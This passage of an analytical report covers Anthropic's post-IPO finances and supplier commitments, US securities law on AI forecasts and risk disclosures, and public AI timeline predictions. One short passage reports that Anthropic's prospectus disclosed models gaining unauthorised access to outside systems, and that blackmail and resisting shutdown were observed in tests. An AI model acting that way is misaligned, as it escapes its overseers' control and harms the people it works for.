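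Anthropic's third quarter may preview, on a small scale, how slower progress in models would affect revenue. thezvi blames the company's slower growth partly on its models having lost ground in practical quality, mainly to OpenAI's, and expects sales to recover with the release of Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, revenue growth depends heavily on having the best model. But he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and a lack of computers may have limited sales, so one quarter's results aren't enough to show how much model quality mattered.

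Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers, and the losses could spread to other companies. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, resell its products and own shares in it. Seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the public sale, including $10 billion by Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents. If Anthropic could not pay, these companies would lose income at the same time as their investments fell in value. TechCentral.ie reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

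### How much growth the commitments require

This simple illustration assumes that Anthropic's annualised revenue of $67.8 billion grows at a steady rate, with a full year of growth already included in the first year's revenue. At 100 per cent a year, Anthropic would take in $136 billion in the first year, $271 billion in the second and $542 billion in the third, when its cumulative revenue would pass $895.4 billion. The last column shows total revenue from October 2026 to the end of 2030, including a quarter of the fifth year's revenue.

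| Yearly growth | Cumulative revenue passes $895.4 billion in | Revenue to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | third year | $2,580 billion |
| 50% | fifth year | $955 billion |
| 25% | sixth year | $540 billion |
| none | fourteenth year | $288 billion |

The middle column leaves out all other costs and doesn't account for when payments are due. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the later amendment is due within 12 months of September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Payments would therefore average about $106 billion a year through 2030, well above current revenue, and about $30 billion a year after that.

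Revenue would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year to match the payments up to 2030. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that Anthropic also spends about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on marketing and on fees to the partners who resell its models. Subtracting that share raises the required growth to about 26 per cent a year, before salaries and other costs. At the third-quarter rate, revenue grew by 47 per cent in a single quarter. Revenue could therefore still cover the payments if growth slowed severely, but not if it stopped.

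Anthropic could meet its payments up to 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised about $118 billion before fees by selling shares, for a total of about $264 billion. With no growth, revenue would fall $163 billion short of the payments, or $218 billion short after marketing and partner fees. If falling prices made revenue shrink by a quarter each year, the gap would be $309 billion even before those fees, and Anthropic would need to cancel contracts, borrow or sell more shares. Shareholders would lose money long before suppliers went unpaid, because the company would have spent their investment on computers that earned less than they cost.

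Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, which means he sees about a 90 per cent chance that growth will be better. This is sensible if the forecast is sound, but if the forecast leaves out the possibility of slower technical progress, the chance of falling below the low case is higher than one in ten. Amodei also said that buying too little capacity is risky, because customers who can't get enough of a model go to a competitor.

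### Growth without better models

An AI company can grow by selling more of the models it already has. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, and the number of customers that had paid it at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months had grown from about 950 to 11,900. Anthropic also says customers want more than its computers can supply. If businesses take years to reorganise their work around AI, much of the demand for today's models is still to come.

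These figures support the reply less than they seem to, because the models improved throughout the same year. The customers who increased their spending ninefold were mostly buying models that had not existed when the year began. The 80 per cent figure, however, overstates how much revenue depends on new models. Customers generally switch to a new model when it is better or cheaper, and if Anthropic had released nothing, many would have kept paying for the old one until a rival offered something better. Neither number is therefore enough to predict what would happen to revenue if every developer's progress slowed at the same time.

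Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. A tenfold rise in usage would restore the lost revenue, but not the lost profit. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of sales. After a 90 per cent price cut, work that now earns a dollar would earn 10 cents and still cost 15 cents to do, unless serving costs fell too. Those costs have been falling. Anthropic says that customers pay about 40 per cent less per task with its Opus 5.5 model than with its predecessor, through lower prices and better efficiency, and that the company kept its margins. Such efficiency gains don't need new web text, so a data shortage might leave them largely intact.

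Slower progress would also reduce the need to train new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at least $5.9 billion going to training, research and internal use and at most 27 per cent of the total to serving customers. A company that only wanted to keep selling its existing models could in principle do without most of that research.

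But the long contracts limit the saving while they last. If Anthropic owes a supplier for chips whether or not it uses them, stopping a training run frees the chips without reducing the bill. The company gains only if it can use the chips to serve more customers, sublet them or drop more expensive capacity. It could fairly quickly drop its short-term rentals, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and it could use its right to leave the SpaceX contract.

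A longer earning life for each model could be worth more. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month after serving costs. A developer that replaces it after six months makes $12 billion in a year from two models, less $6 billion in development costs, so it is left with $6 billion. If it keeps the first model for the whole year and the second half-year's earnings fall by a share x, it is left with

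6 + 6 × (1 − x) − 3 = 9 − 6x billion dollars.

That is more than $6 billion as long as x is less than one half. In this example, slower progress is therefore profitable if competition takes less than half of the earnings of ageing models, and harmful if it takes more. No developer can safely slow down alone, because its rivals would release better models. A data shortage that held back all the leading developers at once would avoid this problem, but competition from open models that were catching up would still increase x.

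### What share prices reveal about a slowdown

Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. On 20 November, the company announced that it had completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, below the offer price (Ali, 2026, *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*). On 3 December they traded at about $121.

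At the offer price, nearly all of the value depends on growth. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent for the third quarter, which excludes share-based pay and charges for matching donations. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion forever with that margin, the company would make about $10 billion a year. An investor who wanted a 10 per cent return would pay about $100 billion for it, one-fifteenth of the price. Even a margin of 40 per cent would justify only about $270 billion. That growth could come from wider use as well as from better models. Investors need not expect AGI, but $1 trillion of yearly revenue would be more than any company in the world earned in 2025.

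A delay that only postponed Anthropic's income would reduce this value modestly, and by far less than losing customers to cheaper rivals would. At a 10 per cent discount rate, $1.10 received a year from now is worth $1 today. A uniform delay of nine and a half months, the mean in the earlier worked example, would therefore lower the value of future income by about 7 per cent. The loss to shareholders would be larger, at about 10 per cent of $1.5 trillion, if the payments to suppliers, worth roughly $520 billion today at the same discount rate, still had to be made on schedule.

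In September 2026, investors had to consider that AI development might slow for reasons unrelated to data. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Altman said he agreed. Valuations suggested for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.5 trillion by late October. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion at the low point of a wider fall in technology shares. The prospect of slower development explains at most part of these declines. AFP attributes the cooling to Anthropic's weaker revenue growth, and the wider fall had other causes too.

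The calls for restraint do not seem to have frightened investors much. Two months after Amodei's essay, they asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. They may have doubted that any slowdown would happen, since Anthropic had said, in thezvi's reading, that it would not slow down on its own. Or they may have thought that a coordinated slowdown would do the company little harm, because the leading developers would keep their lead and could spend less on training. A data shortage would not protect the leaders in the same way, because developers further behind could keep advancing on text the leaders had already used.

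Daily movements in the share price are also weak evidence of when investors expect general AI to arrive. The price rose by 48 per cent between 24 November and 3 December, but investors probably did not change their view of the next decade of AI nearly that much in nine days. Lenders mainly need to judge whether Anthropic can pay them, because if it can, they receive the same interest whether or not general AI arrives. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields about 8.5 per cent. Lenders evidently see some risk that revenue will fall short, though they, like shareholders, can lose money for reasons unrelated to a shortage of text.

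## How companies warn investors and correct earlier claims

Under American securities law, investors who lose money on an AI forecast can't recover it merely because the forecast was wrong. They have to show that the company's statements were false or misleading when it made them. A data shortage could raise the question of whether a forecast was misleading when made, because a developer would see signs of the shortage in its own training runs long before outsiders did.

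### What a company has to disclose

The Securities Act of 1933 governs sales of new shares. Section 11 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. For speeches, interviews and later reports, investors usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, made under it. In those cases, they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

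The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. Even a 10 per cent chance that progress will stall could therefore be material for a company whose share price depends almost entirely on growth.

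Regulation S-K, from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what companies must include in their filings. Item 105 requires them to discuss the material factors that make their shares risky, and discourages warnings that would fit any business. Item 303 requires them to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Neither rule mentions training data, so each company has to judge whether a shortage is serious enough to report.

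In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a company's silence unless it made a statement misleading, even if Item 303 required the company to report the trend it left out. Section 11 does cover the omission of a required fact, even if no statement was misleading.

### When the law protects a forecast

Congress wanted companies to be able to publish forecasts without being sued whenever one proved wrong, so the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour, a rule that blocks private suits over certain forward-looking statements. A statement qualifies if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome different. It also qualifies if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Because the statute joins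 these conditions with "or", several appeals courts have held that meaningful warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false.

In the *Harman* case (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a warning to investors isn't meaningful if it is misleading given what has already happened.

Courts give companies' targets broad protection from investor lawsuits. In 2017, Tesla said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Investors sued, claiming that its managers knew it was not. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Tesla, treating both the goal and the statement that Tesla was on track to meet it as forward-looking.

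The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) or statements by companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC. An AI company's prospectus can contain very large forecasts. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Reuters' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, describes future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". The same words in an annual report could have qualified for the safe harbour if Anthropic had already been a listed company.

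A company going public still has an older defence, the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1993, the appeals court in Philadelphia used it to dismiss claims by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus included a statement of belief that the casino could repay them, but also specific warnings that it might not.

### Opinions, and risks that have already happened

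Many forecasts begin with "we believe". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to such statements. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it omits facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The Court added that a company need not list all the evidence against its view, because investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion.

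Warnings can mislead too, if they describe a present problem as a possible one. In 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024. The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023 because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2019, the SEC had collected $100 million from Facebook over similar wording.

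The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling. Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are warnings about the future and give investors little information about the present. Whether the word "could" in a risk warning is misleading may therefore depend on where investors sue, though many AI developers are based in California, where the stricter rule applies.

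### A developer with disappointing tests

Suppose a developer tells investors that larger models will keep improving. Its scaling law predicted that its next model would reduce the loss by 0.088, but the developer was short of new text and the reduction was only 0.065. Both figures come from the corrected scaling law, which gives them as the gains from using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute with and without new text. The statement is literally true, because the larger model did improve, but investors would not learn from it that the improvement was about a quarter smaller than predicted.

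The table applies the rules to several things the developer might say or leave out.

| What investors hear | Established listed company | Company selling shares for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect our next model to improve as much as the last one did" | The safe harbour applies if the warnings are specific and honest | No safe harbour; *Omnicare* applies, and leaving out the tests could make the opinion misleading |
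| "Our tests show the gains we predicted" | No protection, because this is a false statement of present fact | No protection |
| "A shortage of data could reduce our gains" | Misleading under the Ninth Circuit's rule, because it already has | Misleading for the same reason |
| "AI will change the world" | Too vague to support a suit | Too vague to support a suit |
| Nothing about data or future gains | Silence alone can't support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b) | Liability under section 11 if the rules required disclosure |

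The first row is the hardest to judge. An executive of a listed company could repeat an optimistic forecast after seeing the tests and still avoid liability in a private suit if the warnings were good enough. But if those warnings presented the shortage as only a possibility, a court following *Harman* might disregard them. The company would do better to say that limited new text had cut the gain in recent tests by about a quarter, and that it expected other methods to make up the difference.

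The test results might also not matter, because a shortfall in one small model could be noise, or the developer might already have found enough synthetic data or practice tasks to offset it. Investors would have to show that the results were reliable, that they affected future sales and, under Rule 10b-5, that the speaker knew about them or recklessly ignored them.

### The warnings in AI companies' filings

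Anthropic's prospectus warns that progress could disappoint in several ways. Financial Express quotes its statement that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", along with a warning that runs can last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Anthropic also said that it might not secure enough compute to train competitive models, and that it competes for compute with larger companies that own data centres and design their own chips. It wrote about growth that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

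Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company also told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay at the frontier, and that its sales depend on them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it warned that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing. An investor who read both warnings would know that a technical slowdown, whatever its cause, could become a financial problem.

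Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic lists copyright disputes over how developers train their models as a risk. These disputes threaten its right to use text, which is a different problem from running out of text.

When SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, it told investors that real-time data from its social network X was part of "a significant strategic advantage", and that owning its computing infrastructure "drives rapid, continuous improvements in model performance". The second claim is about the present, so if improvement had been slowing, SpaceX could not have defended it as a forecast, though it might have argued that the words were too vague to mislead anyone. SpaceX also predicted that its next Grok model would have trillions of parameters and be a "step change" in intelligence,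 according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That is a forecast, but the safe harbour did not cover it because SpaceX made it in an initial public offering.

SpaceX was more careful elsewhere. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been promoting data centres in space, but the company warned in its draft prospectus that they relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). It also warned that regulators' inquiries into sexualised images made with Grok could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (quoted by Satter, Wang and Dastin). The Alphabet and Facebook rulings encourage companies to add this kind of statement that a risk has already materialised.

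Anthropic similarly warned that its models might act in harmful ways that nobody had asked for, then disclosed that four of them had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* objects that Anthropic's draft prospectus described blackmail and resisting shutdown as things models could do, although researchers had already seen both in tests.

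The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in January 2026 in Hong Kong, which has no equivalent of the American safe harbour. Under section 40 of the Companies (Winding Up and Miscellaneous Provisions) Ordinance, directors and others responsible for a prospectus must compensate buyers for losses caused by untrue statements, including those that are misleading in their form and context. When MiniMax listed, it was already facing a lawsuit over copyrighted material that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had filed in California in September 2025.

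### How Apple and Tesla revised their promises

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use personal information from a customer's messages and files and carry out tasks across apps. It advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. On 7 March 2025, Apple said the features were taking longer than expected and would arrive "in the coming year", and it withdrew an advertisement that showed them. Three months later, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the first version had not been reliable enough.

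Buyers sued Apple within two weeks of the delay, in *Landsheft v. Apple*, claiming they had paid for features that did not exist. In 2026 Apple reportedly agreed to settle for $250 million. Apple earned $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the settlement is less than one day's profit and would hardly discourage another early announcement on its own.

Shareholders brought their own suit, *Tucker v. Apple*, in June 2025. They allege that when Apple announced the features, it had no working prototype and no reasonable basis for expecting them to be ready for the iPhone 16. The prototype allegation matters most in law. The safe harbour could cover a missed launch date because Apple is an established listed company, but whether a working version existed in June 2024 is a question of fact.

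Tesla kept making its promises for much longer. In October 2016 it said that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and in 2019 Musk, who also runs Tesla, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Shareholders sued in February 2023, after years of missed deadlines. In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed their complaint but allowed them to file a new one. She found that some of the statements were legally protected because they were forward-looking, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that others were false or knowingly misleading.

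Customers got further by suing over the equipment. In January 2025, Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought its Full Self-Driving package. That August, another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let a group of the state's buyers sue together over Tesla's claims about its hardware and its failure to demonstrate a long autonomous drive. The hardware claim depended on whether the computers were good enough when Tesla sold them, so the buyers did not need to prove what Musk had expected to happen by 2020.

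Tesla investors filed another suit, *Morand v. Tesla*, in Texas in August 2025. Tesla began a public test of robotaxis in Austin that June, and passengers' videos soon showed some of the cars speeding and driving in the wrong lane. The investors claim that Tesla had exaggerated how well the technology worked, so this case, too, is partly about what the technology could do at the time.

If an AI company had only predicted better models, lowering its forecast because of scarce data might do little more than reduce its share price. If it had also claimed to have enough data, or had reported test results it did not have, the correction would help investors prove that the earlier claim was false.

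The law doesn't always require a company to correct an earlier claim. The 1995 statute's safe harbour creates no duty to update a forward-looking statement, and appeals courts disagree over whether such a duty exists at all. But a company that repeats an old forecast makes a new statement, which courts can judge by what the company knows at that point. A company going public faces a stricter rule, because its registration statement must be accurate when it takes effect.

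### What regulators have punished

Regulators have mostly pursued companies for exaggerating what their AI already did. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its machine-learning system used clients' data to choose investments, but it had not built a system that could do this. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering software. Presto said the software removed the need for human order-takers, but off-site workers were handling most of the orders.

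The case involving the most money concerned Nate, a private company that raised more than $42 million for its shopping app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases without human help. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud, alleging that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies as well as public ones.

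The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, said that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98 per cent accurate, was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" had misled drivers. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing and avoid having its licence to sell cars suspended, and said in February 2026 that Tesla had made the change.

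In each case, the SEC could compare a claim with something that existed at the time, such as a computer program, a payroll or a test. To punish a false forecast, it would have to show that the speaker disbelieved it, knew of facts that contradicted it or had no reasonable basis for it. The safe harbour blocks only private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast, but it has less reason to when a claim about the present is easier to disprove. A false claim to have found a substitute for human text would therefore be a more likely target than a confident prediction of when general AI will arrive.

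### Whether long lists of risks inform anyone

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, about 30 per cent of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

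Critics say that such lists protect the company more than they help the reader. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* quotes Blaine Townsend, an investment manager who wants more than "risk factors written to protect against liability". He was speaking about the environment, but the complaint applies just as well to data. A company that lists many risks without probabilities gives investors almost no idea which ones to worry about, yet it can still cite the list in court.

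The warnings in a prospectus still count as evidence. The State of AI points out that Anthropic had discussed extreme risks for years with little consequence, whereas in a prospectus it makes a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy its shares. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate but says the parts that matter still deserve attention.

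The reply is strongest for specific warnings. "There is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" would have been true of any developer in any year, so investors can't tell from it whether Anthropic had seen a run fail. If a later filing said that a run had fallen short for lack of suitable data, investors would learn that this had happened and could ask when the company found out. Comparing successive filings is therefore more useful than reading one list of warnings in full, because a change from "could" to "has" shows when the company became willing to admit a problem.

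Even a clear record helps only investors who can still sue. Under section 11, they must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the false statement, and no later than three years after the offering. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, so the three-year limit falls in November 2029, about a year after the median projected date for demand for text to reach the supply. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 up to five years after the false statement, but they must prove the speaker's state of mind.

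Investors suing under section 11 must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That may be hard for those who bought Anthropic shares on the stock exchange. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, so older shares may have been mixed with the new ones from the start.

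## What the public has been told and how dates can be revised without misleading people

A student who chose a different degree because of a company's forecast can't sue under securities law if the forecast turns out to be wrong. For most people, the only remedy for a wrong date is an honest correction, and whether they need one depends on what they expect now.

### What people expect, and when

Polls that ask when advanced AI will arrive produce answers a decade apart. In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "expert-level AI" as systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including writing sophisticated software. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition)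 of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 per cent expected such systems within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

The following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. An AI that writes software as well as human experts could do a day's programming, so half of the people in the earlier survey expected more capable AI by late 2027 than the typical member of the public in this one expected before 2037.

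Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Bryson Gillette's interviewers first described the technology and named four companies working on it, and their list of answers began with "already exists" and "1-2 years". People who chose "already exists" presumably count towards the 49 per cent. The institute's public panel had to forecast a specific measurement. Its members were largely engaged people from earlier studies, reweighted to match the population.

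That panel was too cautious about the near future. Its median forecast for the longest such task by the end of 2026 was three hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of three hours and six minutes. The public's median forecasts of three hours in 2026 and eight hours in 2037 imply one doubling about every seven years, while forecasters who follow the trend put the doubling time at four or five months.

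Expectations also differ by country. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, Americans surveyed in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence within five years. Many Swedish respondents in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away.

Most pollsters ask what AI will do and attach a distant date or none. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In its question-by-question results, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent (Pew Research Center, *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of those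 in work were worried about their own job.

In the earlier worked example, a data shortage moved the median date by seven months, which would hardly change anyone's answer about the next 20 years. The sixth premise, that people are relying on early dates, is therefore weak for the general public. It is stronger for people whose decisions depend on a particular year, and many of the years they have heard came from the heads of AI laboratories.

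### The dates that laboratory leaders gave

| Speaker | When | What they said | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Date passed, not met |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Date passed, partly met |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI would write 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve | Both dates passed, met at most in some companies |
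| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Period under way |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | Period begins in 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Period ends in 2030 |

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. Models now beat most people on many tests, but according to Naam's figures they do far worse at real research. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or by 2027 at the latest. He had moved the date by a year or two without explaining why his first forecast was wrong.

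Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. In October 2025 he said AI was writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, but his forecast had been about code in general, and nobody counts all the world's code. The share also depends on whether it includes code that programmers threw away or rewrote.

The AI agents Altman predicted did arrive, mostly in programming. He had said only that they "may" change what companies produce, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. If he had given a probability, readers could at least have compared it with his other forecasts.

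### Who acts on a date

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. An American who started medical school that autumn would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, when US hospitals offered a record number of training places in the specialty, about 1,200. Software had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still wanted radiologists. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly.

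A date that is too late can do as much damage as one that is too early.

| Who is planning | If the date is too early | If the date is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Gives up a career that would have lasted | Spends years and money training for work that has shrunk |
| Worker | Retrains or leaves a good job before it is necessary | Looks for new work at the same time as many colleagues |
| Government preparing for job losses | Pays for retraining in skills that may themselves go out of date | Has no programme ready when unemployment rises |
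| Government or utility planning electricity | Builds power stations that customers pay for and data centres don't use | Faces shortages and higher prices |

The best date to plan for depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose that each year of preparing too soon costs c, and each year of being unprepared costs u. The total expected cost is lowest if people are ready by the date at which the chance that the AI has already arrived is

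c ÷ (c + u).

If being unprepared for advanced AI would be three times as bad as preparing too soon, people should be ready by the date when a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance that it will have arrived. If preparing too soon would be three times as bad as being unprepared, they should wait until the date when that chance reaches 75 per cent.

In the earlier illustrative forecast, adding the possible data shortage moves the 25 per cent date by less than two months, from 2.8 to 2.9 years, and the 75 per cent date by about a year and a half, from 8.9 to about 10.4 years. A government preparing for sudden unemployment should therefore hardly change its schedule, while a utility that fears building too much could reasonably wait the extra year and a half.

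### How promises turn into obligations

Companies and researchers also act on their own forecasts. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues reviewed research on how claims about a technology's future influence its development. A researcher promises a result, a funder finances the work, and rivals join in because they fear being left out. By then, budgets and careers depend on the promise, so the researcher has to deliver what began as a possibility. Borup and colleagues also discuss evidence that people close to the research tend to see its uncertainties more clearly than those who pay for it or use it.

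Machine translation went through this cycle in the 1950s and 1960s. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. American agencies, which were anxious to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of experts that the agencies had set up, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The committee saw no immediate prospect of a useful system, and US government funding nearly stopped for more than a decade.

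Borup and colleagues explain how the money arrived better than they explain when it stopped. Dostert's deadline passed in 1959 at the latest, but the agencies kept paying for another seven years. They stopped after the committee compared the machines with human translators, who were cheaper and not in short supply. The committee's judgement was too sweeping, because in 1970 the US Air Force began using a system called Systran to produce rough translations that its readers found good enough.

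In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, partly because of disputes over a robotics group in Edinburgh. In his 1973 report, Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He considered industrial automation and computer models of the brain promising, and most strongly criticised the work meant to connect them, especially robots. Public funding still shrank across the field, and AI research survived at only a few universities until the government launched a large computing programme in 1983. Researchers who had promised little lost funding along with those who had promised too much, because all their work was called AI.

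The comparison with today fails on revenue. The $20 million spent on machine translation would be about $200 million at today's prices, roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers pay for what the models can do now, so they would not cancel merely because general AI was late, and no single committee could cut off that income.

But revenue protects only the part of the business that today's models can support. Anthropic has binding commitments to suppliers of about $900 billion, and meeting them depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Research without customers, including much academic and safety research, depends on funders who believe in its future. If a missed date made investors or governments lose faith in AI, that research could suffer first, even if its researchers had never promised a date.

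### Revising forecasts in public

The AI Futures Project offers a better example of how to correct a forecast, because it publishes dated revisions and explains them. In April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half, the organization reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". It gave three reasons for the change besides METR's revised measurements. Newer models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long each doubling takes. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

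A list like this lets readers separate evidence from judgement. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, that is about six months, more than a third of the total change, though it would be less on the accelerating curve he prefers. A reader less impressed by the model could add the six months back and keep the other changes.

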